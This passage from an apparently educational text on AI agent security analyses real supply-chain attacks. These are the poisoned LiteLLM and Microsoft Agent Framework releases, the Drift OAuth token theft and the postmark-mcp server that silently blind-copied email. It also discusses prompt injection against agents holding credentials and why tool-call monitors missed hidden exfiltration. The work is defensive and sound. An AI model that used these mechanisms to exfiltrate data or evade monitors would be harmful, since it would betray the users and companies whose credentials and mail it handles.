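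## Agent libraries: the poisoned releases of LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework

Sandboxing an agent's shell commands does not protect against malicious code in the harness itself. Such code can arrive through a library. In 2026, attackers put malware into LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework, two libraries for building agents. LiteLLM gives a program one interface to more than 100 models, and companies can also run it as an API router. Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for writing agents. Developers install both from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry of Python software.

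Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name that resembles a popular one. In these two cases the attackers published under the genuine names, so checking the name carefully would not have protected developers.

### The two incidents

The main sources for the March incident are PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The most detailed account of the November one is *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), from the cloud security company Wiz.

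| | LiteLLM | Microsoft Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 |
| First upload | 24 March 2026, 10:39 UTC | 17 November 2026, 20:35 UTC |
| Time available | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) or about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) | 45 to 55 minutes |
| Usual downloads | 15–20 million a week | About 41,000 a week |
| Downloads of the malicious versions | More than 119,000 | No published count |
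| Main targets | Cloud, server and database credentials; cryptocurrency wallets | Credentials for Azure and for build servers |
| Cause | Publishing token stolen through the Trivy scanner | Unconfirmed |

PyPI's figure for how long the malicious LiteLLM releases were available is more credible than LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes. The first user report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload, when the releases would already have been gone by LiteLLM's account. The download count also fits PyPI's figure better. LiteLLM normally has at most about 2,000 downloads a minute, so 40 minutes would produce about 80,000 even if every download were of a malicious version. To be safe, LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC, by which time it and PyPI had deleted the files.

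The 119,000 downloads are not a count of victims, because automated systems often download a package again each time they run. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives a total of 434,000 affected software pipelines. That is more than three per download, so either many pipelines shared stored copies or the figure covers more than these two releases.

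The Microsoft incident was far smaller. The package usually gets about four downloads a minute, which would mean around 200 in that time, including some of older versions. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free service for testing web requests, which captured at most 50 requests, according to Read. Each of those could still contain working keys to a company's cloud account.

### What the malware could reach

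The security testing company NetSPI explains in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* that LiteLLM was an attractive target because it handles the keys for every model provider it connects to, so one compromise can expose all of them. The malware could reach more than the keys a developer had given to LiteLLM, because a library has all the rights of the program that loads it.

The malware in LiteLLM searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, the user's command history and SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that it also tried to spread across groups of servers and install a backdoor. The article attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and quotes an FBI official, Brett Leatherman, who expected the stolen credentials to lead to more break-ins and extortion attempts.

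The malware in Microsoft's package mainly targeted Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and build servers, which turn source code into finished software. It searched up to 300 other running programs and up to 60 credential files (80 in the second version) for passwords and keys. It also tried to obtain new credentials. Azure can issue temporary tokens to programs running on its machines so that nobody has to store a password there, and malware on the same machine can request them too. It's unclear whether these requests worked. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports the security company JFrog's finding that one type of request was malformed and would have failed.

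A library's code normally runs only when a program loads it. This was true of LiteLLM 1.82.7, where the malware was in the part of the library that runs the router (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). But an installed package can also add a startup file, and Python can run code from that file whenever any Python program starts in the same environment (a set of installed packages that programs share). This feature is meant to help packages adjust where Python looks for code. LiteLLM 1.82.8 and both malicious versions of Microsoft's package used it to start the malware.

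Once installed, the malware could therefore run even if the agent never used the library. Running a test or opening a code editor could start it. So could removing the package in the usual way, because the standard uninstaller is a Python program. The email assistant's TCB therefore includes every package in the harness's environment, including dependencies that nobody on the team has heard of. LiteLLM warned that some agent frameworks and MCP servers could have installed its package as a dependency.

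The startup file also led to the discovery of the LiteLLM attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the malware started another Python program, which started the malware again, and so on until one user's computer ran out of memory. The user traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), the attackers then flooded the public discussion with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it, so users could not rely on the project's own page for warnings.

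### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known security flaws. On 19 March, attackers used one of the project's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy, as Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes. They also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service, so projects that specified an old version by its label received the malicious one.

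LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes each release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that together let the attackers through. The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to use, so it ran the malicious one. All the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, so Trivy could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived tokens for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers took the PyPI token and uploaded their own versions directly, without changing LiteLLM's main source code.

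Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the same campaign to attacks on JavaScript packages, another security scanner and, three days after LiteLLM, the PyPI package Telnyx. PyPI describes this as a cycle in which the attackers use credentials stolen from one project's users to poison the next project.

### What is known about the Microsoft case

Nobody has confirmed how the attacker was able to publish Microsoft's package. Microsoft's public repository contained no release numbered 1.26.1 and no trace of the malicious code. A genuine release includes a copy of the source and a matching version of the framework's core, and 1.26.1 had neither. Read concludes that someone may have built 1.26.1 outside the normal process and uploaded it directly to PyPI.

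SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an attacker had already used a stolen PyPI token to publish malicious versions of durabletask, another Microsoft package. Wiz has not linked the two incidents, and the one in November may have involved more than a stolen token. Microsoft told The Register, a technology news site, that it had made some repositories private while it investigated "malicious content". The Register suggested that someone had broken into an administrator's GitHub account, but no one else has confirmed this.

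Microsoft had not published a cause by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies. On 1 December, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that Microsoft advised rebuilding affected environments and replacing any credentials the malware might have exposed.

The attacker uploaded 1.26.2 after a clean version had already replaced 1.26.1. The new release contained similar malware under different file names. Deleting a malicious release protects people who have not yet installed it, but the attacker can upload another until someone takes away their ability to publish.

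### The registry, the pipeline and the scanner

If the furniture company's email assistant uses LiteLLM, its guarantee that no customer email leaks depends on a long chain of outsiders. PyPI has to deliver the file that LiteLLM's maintainers published. The maintainers have to protect their accounts and publishing tokens, and their build pipeline has to package the code they wrote. No tool that runs in the pipeline can alter the package or steal the secrets. In March, that chain included an automated account at Trivy, a tool the furniture company did not install.

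Trivy was in the TCB because it ran with access to the publishing token. A scanner only needs to read the code and report problems. If LiteLLM had run Trivy on a machine with no secrets and published from another, a malicious Trivy could have given false reports but could not have stolen the token. After the attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments, and replaced stored publishing tokens with temporary ones. It also began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software.

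The new pipeline published malware seven months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this third attack to a mistake in May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. The company soon noticed and removed the file, but never revoked the key.

The key gave access to an experimental platform where LiteLLM ran agents that proposed code changes. For this, the platform held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and steal the token. With it, they could change any of LiteLLM's repositories, and they also used it to steal tokens from two engineers. The agents needed permission to propose changes, and the attacker could have done far less damage with a token limited to that.

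The attacker then tried to make the release system package code from a malicious repository. When they could not get approval for that change, they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had relaxed this rule to release fixes faster. It now let any two engineers approve a release, and the attacker had tokens from two. On 21 October the pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 containing malware. It stayed on PyPI for about 1 hour 43 minutes, and the Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer.

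### What each defence removes from the set

Five common defences would have had different effects on the three attacks.

| Defence | Who no longer needs to be trusted | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Microsoft, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Anyone who can publish a later version | Would have helped | Would have helped | Would have helped |
| Hash checking | Anyone who can replace a file after the developer chose it | Little benefit beyond pinning | Little benefit beyond pinning | Little benefit beyond pinning |
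| Short-lived publishing credentials | Anyone who steals a publishing token and uses it later | Probably, if the scanner ran separately | No | Depends on the cause |
| Provenance records | Anyone who can upload a file but cannot run the official pipeline | Only if earlier releases had records | No | Probably, if the attacker uploaded directly |
| Delayed adoption | Anyone whose malware others catch during the delay | Would have helped | Would have helped | Would have helped |

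Version pinning means asking for an exact version instead of the newest one. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations during the March attack were unpinned. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies. Pinning also has to cover the packages that a library installs, or one of them could still fetch the newest LiteLLM. Even with pinning, the developer has to trust the publisher again at each upgrade.

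A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A lock file can store the hash of every package, and the installer rejects any file that does not match. This removes the registry from the TCB for packages the developer has already chosen, because an altered file would have a different hash. In all three attacks on LiteLLM and Microsoft's package, the attackers published new versions and did not change the old files, so pinning an earlier version was enough to avoid them, even without hashes.

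Hashes would have mattered more for users of Trivy's add-on. The attackers moved its version labels to malicious code, so a project that pinned the add-on by label could still receive malware, while one that pinned it by hash would have kept the old version. But a hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. If a developer first locked LiteLLM during the attack, they would have recorded the malicious version's hash, and every later check would have passed.

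Waiting before installing new releases is the simplest way to avoid malicious ones like these without inspecting them. PyPI gives the example of an installer that ignores anything less than three days old. Each of the malicious releases of LiteLLM and Microsoft's package disappeared from PyPI in under three hours, so even a one-day delay would have kept them out. Security fixes also arrive late, however, unless the developer makes an exception for them.

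A delay helps only if someone else finds the malware first. In March, a user found it after their computer crashed, and such discoveries would become rarer if everyone waited. But security researchers also scan new uploads. In November, researchers at OX Security were already studying Microsoft's 1.26.1 when the second version appeared 33 minutes after it. Strictly speaking, the publisher stays in the TCB, because malware that goes unnoticed for three days still gets through.

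Developers who install packages can adopt those three defences on their own, but the other two depend on the publisher. PyPI offers Trusted Publishers, a system that recognises a project's build pipeline and issues it a temporary token for each release. With this system, LiteLLM would not have needed the long-lived PyPI token that attackers stole in March. But if the scanner had still shared an environment with the publishing step, malware there could have stolen or requested a temporary token and used it at once. The malware in Microsoft's package tried to obtain temporary cloud tokens from build servers in much the same way.

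A provenance record is a signed statement of which pipeline produced a file and from what source. It lets users detect files uploaded outside that pipeline. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, which can produce such records, only after the March attack, so users had no records to check the malicious versions against. For Microsoft's durabletask package, even a manual check would have shown that the repository had no matching release. Checking that a package's PyPI page links to the right repository is not enough. SafeDep points out that the malicious versions of durabletask linked to Microsoft's real repository, because the attacker had copied the details from a genuine release.

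Both defences move trust from whoever holds a publishing token to whoever controls the pipeline. That is usually an improvement, but it did not help in October, when the attacker controlled the pipeline. The attacker did not need to steal a publishing token or forge a signature, and the release would have passed a check that it came from LiteLLM's official pipeline. Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored signing key, so attackers have no such key to steal, but this would not stop someone who can make the pipeline sign a malicious release.

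Requiring approval from a device in the office protects better against stolen tokens, as long as nobody can turn the requirement off remotely. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the requirement even if LiteLLM had not relaxed it. The TCB for every LiteLLM release therefore included the owner's account, the agent platform that stored its token, and anyone who found the key to that platform.

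Avoiding a library also avoids the other libraries it depends on. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the library that Mistral, a model provider, offers for calling its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly and does not install that library. Developers who do this have to write and maintain the request code themselves, and that code joins the TCB. However, a few hundred lines that a team wrote for one purpose are easier to check than a large package that changes every week.

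## Stored credentials: the theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

The malware in those packages stole credentials from the machines that ran it. An attacker can also steal credentials from a vendor that stores them for its customers, without touching the customers' machines. In 2025 an attacker stole credentials this way from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft.

Businesses put Drift on their websites to answer visitors' questions and estimate how likely each visitor is to buy (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Many also connected it to Salesforce, an online service that stores customer and sales records, so that Drift could pass on what visitors told it. The attacker stole the credentials for these connections and used them to copy the businesses' Salesforce data.

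### What an access token allows

Drift's connections used OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to their account at another service without revealing their password. An administrator logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues an access token, a string of characters that Drift sends with every request to show that it has permission. The token's scope lists what it permits, such as reading contacts. Access tokens usually expire, so Salesforce can also issue a refresh token, which Drift exchanges for a new access token without asking the administrator again.

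Tokens like these are normally bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that anyone who possesses a bearer token can use it without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. A thief can therefore send requests straight to Salesforce from their own computer. These requests bypass the chat agent and its model, so training the model to resist prompt injection does not stop them. A second login step does not stop them either, because the administrator has already logged in.

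### From a GitHub account to customers' support cases

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

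CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into either GitHub or AWS. Mandiant's final summary partly explains this. The attacker searched for secrets using GitHub personal access tokens, which programmers create to use instead of passwords, and took some secrets that Salesloft kept in its software's settings. Those secrets may have given the attacker access to the AWS environment, but Salesloft has not confirmed this.

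Google's report on the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords and keys to other services, including AWS.

Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and other services for websites, published a detailed account of its own case. The attacker first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent part of the next few days checking what data the system held and how many requests it would accept. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. Some customers had included keys in their support requests, though Cloudflare doesn't ask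 for them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare learned three days later that it was a victim. Salesloft at first wrongly told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025) lists Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services whose tokens the attacker took. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September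 and restored it on 16 September.

Estimates of the number of victims differ. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers" and Cloudflare to hundreds. Google's figure may include companies whose tokens the attacker held but could not use, so "hundreds" is the safest description.

It's also unclear who stole the tokens. In August 2025 a Google analyst had seen no compelling evidence linking the theft to any known group. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the theft and later attacks on two other vendors to ShinyHunters, a criminal group.

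### One vendor's store in hundreds of TCBs

Suppose a company wanted to guarantee that no outsider could read its support cases. If it gave Drift a token that could read them, the TCB for that guarantee included Drift's token store. It also included Salesloft's GitHub account and AWS environment if an attacker could reach the store through them. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce itself, and a customer could have lost the data even if it made no mistakes in running its own systems.

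Any Cloudflare customer who had pasted a key into a support request depended on Cloudflare's Salesforce system to keep it secret, and therefore on the vendor of a chatbot on Cloudflare's website, though few could have known this.

The same kind of theft has happened at least twice since. From late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), more than 200 organisations were exposed. Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an attacker broke into the systems that connect Klue, a market intelligence service, to its customers' sales data. At least five of the affected customers were cybersecurity companies, according to Poireault's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (2026).

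### Making a stolen token less useful

Five security and technology companies that used Drift had very different outcomes. The table draws on statements by Cloudflare, Okta (*The Salesloft incident*, 2025), Elastic and Sophos (2025), and on an SC Media report about Palo Alto Networks.

| Company | How it had connected Drift | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | To Salesforce | Text of support cases, with 104 API tokens |
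| Palo Alto Networks | To Salesforce | Business contacts, sales account data and basic support case data |
| Elastic | To at least one email account | Possible access to that account; nothing from Salesforce |
| Okta | To Salesforce, from approved network addresses only | Nothing: Salesforce refused the stolen token |
| Sophos | Not directly to Salesforce | Nothing known by 3 September, with one supplier still to reply |

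Sophos had no permission in place. For companies that did want the connection, a narrower scope would have limited the loss. A chatbot that passes on visitors' details has to create records and perhaps look up existing customers, but it's hard to see why it would need to export every support case. Cloudflare now advises companies to apply least privilege to every outside application and never to connect one through an administrator's account.

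Short credential lifetimes give limited protection. The attacker stole refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so the expiry of an access token might not have stopped them. Replacing all credentials regularly is stronger, and Cloudflare now does this every week. The attacker was active in Cloudflare's Salesforce system for about four and a half days, so weekly replacement would have had roughly a 65% chance of interrupting them. But the export took only three minutes, and an attacker who expected the token to expire could have done it on the first day. The new token would also have gone into the same store at Drift, where an attacker who still had access could have stolen it.

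Okta's experience is the best evidence for tying a token to its rightful user. Drift had published the network addresses it used, and Okta had configured Salesforce to reject requests from anywhere else. When the attacker tried a stolen token from another address, Salesforce rejected the request. Okta calls this restriction the most important control in its defence, but says it is a lot of work to set up. Many online services don't offer it.

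Another method is to bind the token to a cryptographic key that only the legitimate application holds. Okta recommends doing this with mutual TLS or DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). With DPoP, the application signs a short proof with its private key for each request, so a thief can't use the token without the key. This removes the token store from the TCB only if the vendor keeps the key somewhere else. Neither mutual TLS nor DPoP stops an attacker who can send requests from inside the vendor's systems. That is a serious limit here because the attacker had entered Drift's cloud environment.

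### A broker that keeps the secret out of the sandbox

A more immediate risk for companies that run their own agents is that the agent itself could leak a token. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this problem in an early version of Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. Code that the model wrote ran in the same container (an isolated environment for programs) as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read them. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' scope, but judged that this relied on guesses about what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token. It decided instead to put the tokens where the model's code could not reach them.

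The result is a credential broker, a service that holds secrets and attaches them to an agent's requests after they leave the sandbox. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* documents the process. For a secret that a program would normally read from its settings, such as an API key, it works as follows:

1. The developer's application stores the secret in a vault, a collection of credentials that belongs to one user. Anthropic's API accepts the secret but never returns it.
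2. The developer lists the hosts (internet addresses) that may receive the secret, and can specify that it may appear only in a request's header, where services usually expect a key.
3. The application starts a session for the agent and names the user's vault.
4. The sandbox receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the secret. The agent's code puts the placeholder in its request.
5. As the request leaves the sandbox, the broker checks the destination. If the developer has approved it, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real secret. Otherwise the request goes out with the placeholder still in it.
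6. The outside service checks the secret and sends its answer back to the sandbox.

When the model calls a tool on an MCP server, the call goes to a proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the matching token from the vault and calls the server. Neither the model nor the harness receives the token. The broker also refreshes expired OAuth tokens and periodically checks the vault so that replaced credentials take effect in running sessions.

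hi120ki, in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, concludes that this design eliminates token theft by prompt injection. That is true of the secrets the broker handles, but there are exceptions. The broker changes only outgoing requests. If a program uses a stored secret to obtain a temporary token, the service's reply brings that token into the sandbox unhidden. Anthropic tells developers to do such exchanges outside the sandbox and store the result in the vault.

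OpenAI documents a similar broker for its hosted agents. Docker, which makes container software, offers one that runs on the user's computer, outside the agent's sandbox.

### What the broker still has to be trusted with

For the guarantee "nobody copies the mailbox token", a broker removes the model, the code it writes and the skills it loads from the TCB, as long as they run where the secret never appears. The broker and its vault join the TCB. A hosted vault holds many customers' credentials, as Drift's store did, so it could also become a target. A broker alone would not have prevented the Drift theft, because the attacker took the tokens from Salesloft's cloud, not from an agent's sandbox. Docker's version avoids a central store, but the user's own machine has to be secure.

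The broker's policy is also in the TCB. Anthropic strongly recommends a list of approved hosts, but lets developers allow every host. If they do, a misled agent could send a request to an attacker's server and the broker would supply the real secret. Unless the developer restricts the secret to the header, the broker also inserts it into the body of a request, which often contains text the agent is working with.

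The identity system establishes who each user is and which credentials they may use. In Anthropic's design, the developer's application chooses the vault for each session. If it attached Alice's vault to Bob's session, the broker would give Bob's agent Alice's access. AWS's token vault guards against this by releasing a credential only to the combination of agent and user that obtained it. Someone still has to approve each connection initially. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes another group that phoned companies, posed as IT support and persuaded employees to approve a malicious application, to which Salesforce then issued a genuine token.

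A broker has no way to check whether the user wanted a request. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, code in the sandbox fetches the details of a GitHub account. Printing the secret in the sandbox would show only the placeholder, but the request succeeds because the broker adds the real token as the request leaves. A misled agent can use the token in the same way. If a customer's message persuades the furniture company's email assistant to forward other customers' complaints to a stranger, the request goes to the company's usual mail host, so the broker approves the destination and attaches the token.

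The attacker is still worse off than with a copied token, because they have to work through the agent, one session at a time, and the company can record the requests and end the session. The Drift attacker could use the tokens from their own computers until someone revoked them. Companies can reduce the remaining risk by limiting what the agent may do. Another of OpenAI's examples gives an agent only two GitHub tools, one to search for reported issues and one to read them. The email assistant can't be limited to searching and reading, because it has to send replies.

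## Tool servers: the postmark-mcp package

A credential broker can check where a request is going, but not whether the tool server has added something to it, as an email tool server did in September 2025. Postmark delivers email, such as receipts and password resets, for other companies' software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had put an MCP server on GitHub so that agents could send mail through Postmark. Another developer copied the code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The first fifteen versions were harmless. From version 1.0.16, the package sent the developer a blind copy of outgoing email.

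The security company Koi reported the package on 25 September and called it the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. Postmark responded that it was not involved with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

### What Koi observed and what it estimated

Koi's researchers found the added line of code and the address it copied mail to. They recorded about 1,500 downloads a week. The developer didn't reply when they contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. Existing installations continued to copy email until users removed them.

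Nobody has published a count of stolen emails. Koi's "guestimate" is 3,000 to 15,000 a day. Koi assumed that 20% of a week's downloads, or 300, were in active use, that each was at a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

Sources also differ on how long the package had existed. Koi implies that it was legitimate "for months". Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. The Hacker News gives the same upload date and dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. A record stored by the security company ReversingLabs, *postmark-mcp v1.0.9*, also fits a mid-September start. The package was therefore clean for about two days and was about ten days old when Koi reported it.

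Koi's estimate looks too high given the package's short history. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads across as many as 19 versions, an average of roughly 90 each. As with LiteLLM, automated systems probably account for many of these downloads, and some were of clean versions.

The package may also have copied fewer emails than Koi's phrase "every email" suggests. In the code that Snyk published from version 1.0.18, the tool for sending ordinary messages adds the blind copy, but the tool for sending messages from Postmark templates does not. Companies often use templates for password resets and receipts, which were among the emails Koi worried about most.

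### Why a better model would not have helped

Suppose the furniture company's email assistant uses this package to answer a complaint. The model calls the sending tool with the customer's address, a subject and a reply. The server adds the package's developer as a hidden recipient, passes the message to Postmark and reports success, naming only the customer.

The model made the correct tool call, so training it to resist malicious instructions would have made no difference. A prompt filter would have found nothing, because the model's input contained no such instructions. The tool's name, description and inputs were the same as in the clean version. An employee who approved each email before sending would have seen the correct recipient and text.

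A monitor that checks the model's tool calls would have missed the theft too, because the server added the recipient after the check. So designs that treat the model as untrusted still have to trust the tool server, unless something also checks what the server does.

### Local and remote servers

Users ran postmark-mcp on their own machines. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that a local server runs under the user's identity, with access to the user's files and to the settings where programs often keep keys. The protocol doesn't restrict this access. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and the standard connection between a harness and a local server is not a sandbox. The package could therefore have stolen passwords and documents unrelated to email, though there are no reports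 that it did.

A remote server runs on its operator's computers and receives only what the harness sends it, such as the inputs to each call and perhaps an access token, so it can't open files on the user's laptop. But a remote version of postmark-mcp would have received the same emails and could have copied them too. Its operator could also have changed the code at any time, without the user installing anything.

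Remote servers may also be open to strangers. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, tested 414 of them, and found 68 vulnerabilities. Of the servers tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth to control access, though some of these may have used another kind of login or offered only public data. Servers also disappeared quickly, with 41.6% of those in one scan gone by the next, three days later.

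### How much servers change

Approval of one version of a server may not suit the next. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed "silently", meaning that their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. Much of this was probably harmless editing, since 36.4% had changed their description.

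More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had kept the same name while their remote address changed to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor the user's harness can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show when a tool has changed.

Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found none with obvious malicious instructions in its tool descriptions, although the scanner would have missed disguised ones. The most common serious problem was accepting connections without proper access control, which affected about 7% of servers after correction for false alarms. None of the scan's eight categories covered a hidden email recipient, so a server like postmark-mcp could have passed.

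Servers can also break a guarantee by mistake. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 publicly listed flaws in MCP software as of February 2026, most of high or critical severity. Impersonation has also continued. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* describes an npm package that had a name similar to the official GitHub server's and sent details of each computer that installed it to the package's author.

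### How well scanners detect malicious tools

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, tested whether scanners can find malicious code in tools. They listed 13 harmful behaviours in three groups:

- Five break confidentiality, for example by stealing files or credentials.
- Four break integrity, for example by deleting data or planting false records in the agent's memory.
- Four break availability, for example by encrypting files or using up the computer's processing power.

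The researchers had coding models write 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour, and checked in an isolated environment that each one worked. They then added this code to 5,727 real tools and kept another 4,846 real tools unchanged for comparison. When they ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, every one misbehaved while still doing its advertised job, as postmark-mcp had.

The table shows three of the six scanners they tested, and a combination that raises an alarm if any of the six does. Miss rates are averages over the 13 behaviours, and false alarms are counted per code repository.

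| Scanner | Malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs | 100% | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| Bandit, which looks for risky Python code | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner, built for tool servers | 70% | 63% | Under 1% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

The combined scanner had the highest accuracy, 81.4%, but about 86% of the test cases were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher. Most tools in real collections are harmless, and the combined scanner would flag about 660 of every 1,000 harmless repositories. Two of the researchers examined 200 of the flagged real tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

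Results varied widely between behaviours. Cisco's scanner caught 86% of the altered tools that sent their inputs to an outside server, the behaviour closest to postmark-mcp's. But postmark-mcp only added a recipient to a normal request and never contacted a server run by its developer, which probably makes it harder to recognise as malicious. Koi's product flagged version 1.0.16 because it behaved differently from earlier versions. That approach needs a clean version to compare with, and Koi's report gives no false-alarm rate for it.

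### What four defences would have changed

When a user approves a server, the harness can store a fixed manifest, a record of each tool's name, description and inputs, and ask for approval again if any of these change. This helps against a server that later adds malicious instructions to a description. It would not have detected version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, which changed only the code behind the tool.

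Kraishan also recommends pinning the hash of a local server's package and the host of a remote server. Pinning the hash would have protected only people who already had a clean version of postmark-mcp, and the clean versions were the newest for only about two days. Waiting three days before installing a new release would have avoided the poisoned LiteLLM releases but not the malicious versions of postmark-mcp, which stayed on npm for about a week.

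Signed releases show who published a package. Nobody needed to steal an account in this case, and the developer could have validly signed version 1.0.16. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) similarly points out that npm's plans for trusted publishers don't stop people from choosing an unofficial package. Signing would have helped only if the user or the harness had required a signature from Postmark or a provenance record that led to Postmark's repository. The package could not have met either requirement.

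Running each server in its own sandbox would have limited what else the package could steal. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises harness developers to run local servers with minimal privileges and restricted access to files and the network. A malicious email server in its own sandbox can't read the user's documents or other servers' keys. The package could still have copied the emails, because it needed their text and permission to send them.

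Limits on outbound connections would also have let the copies through, because the server had to contact Postmark, and Postmark delivered the blind copies along with the real messages. For the same reason, Snyk's advice to block the developer's domain on the company's network would not have stopped them. Limits would have stopped the package from sending stolen files directly to a server the developer controlled. However, a strict list of approved hosts would also have broken the package's ability to fetch attachments from any web address the agent supplied.

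To stop the theft, a company would have needed a check between the tool server and Postmark that compared the recipients in each outgoing request with those in the agent's call. That check would have to understand Postmark's request format, and it would become part of the TCB. Installing the genuine server from GitHub was simpler, and Semgrep says it would have been enough to avoid the attack. Postmark already handles every message it delivers, so using its own server adds code to the TCB but doesn't require trusting another company.

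## Skills and plugins: malware in agent marketplaces

Anyone who read the code of postmark-mcp could have found the line that copied users' email, but a malicious skill may contain no malicious code, because a skill can consist entirely of written instructions. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill presented as a Yahoo Finance tool. The package contained almost no code, and none of VirusTotal's antivirus programs flagged it. But its instructions required users to first download and run a program from an untrusted source, which is how its publisher delivered malware.

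### Text that the agent obeys

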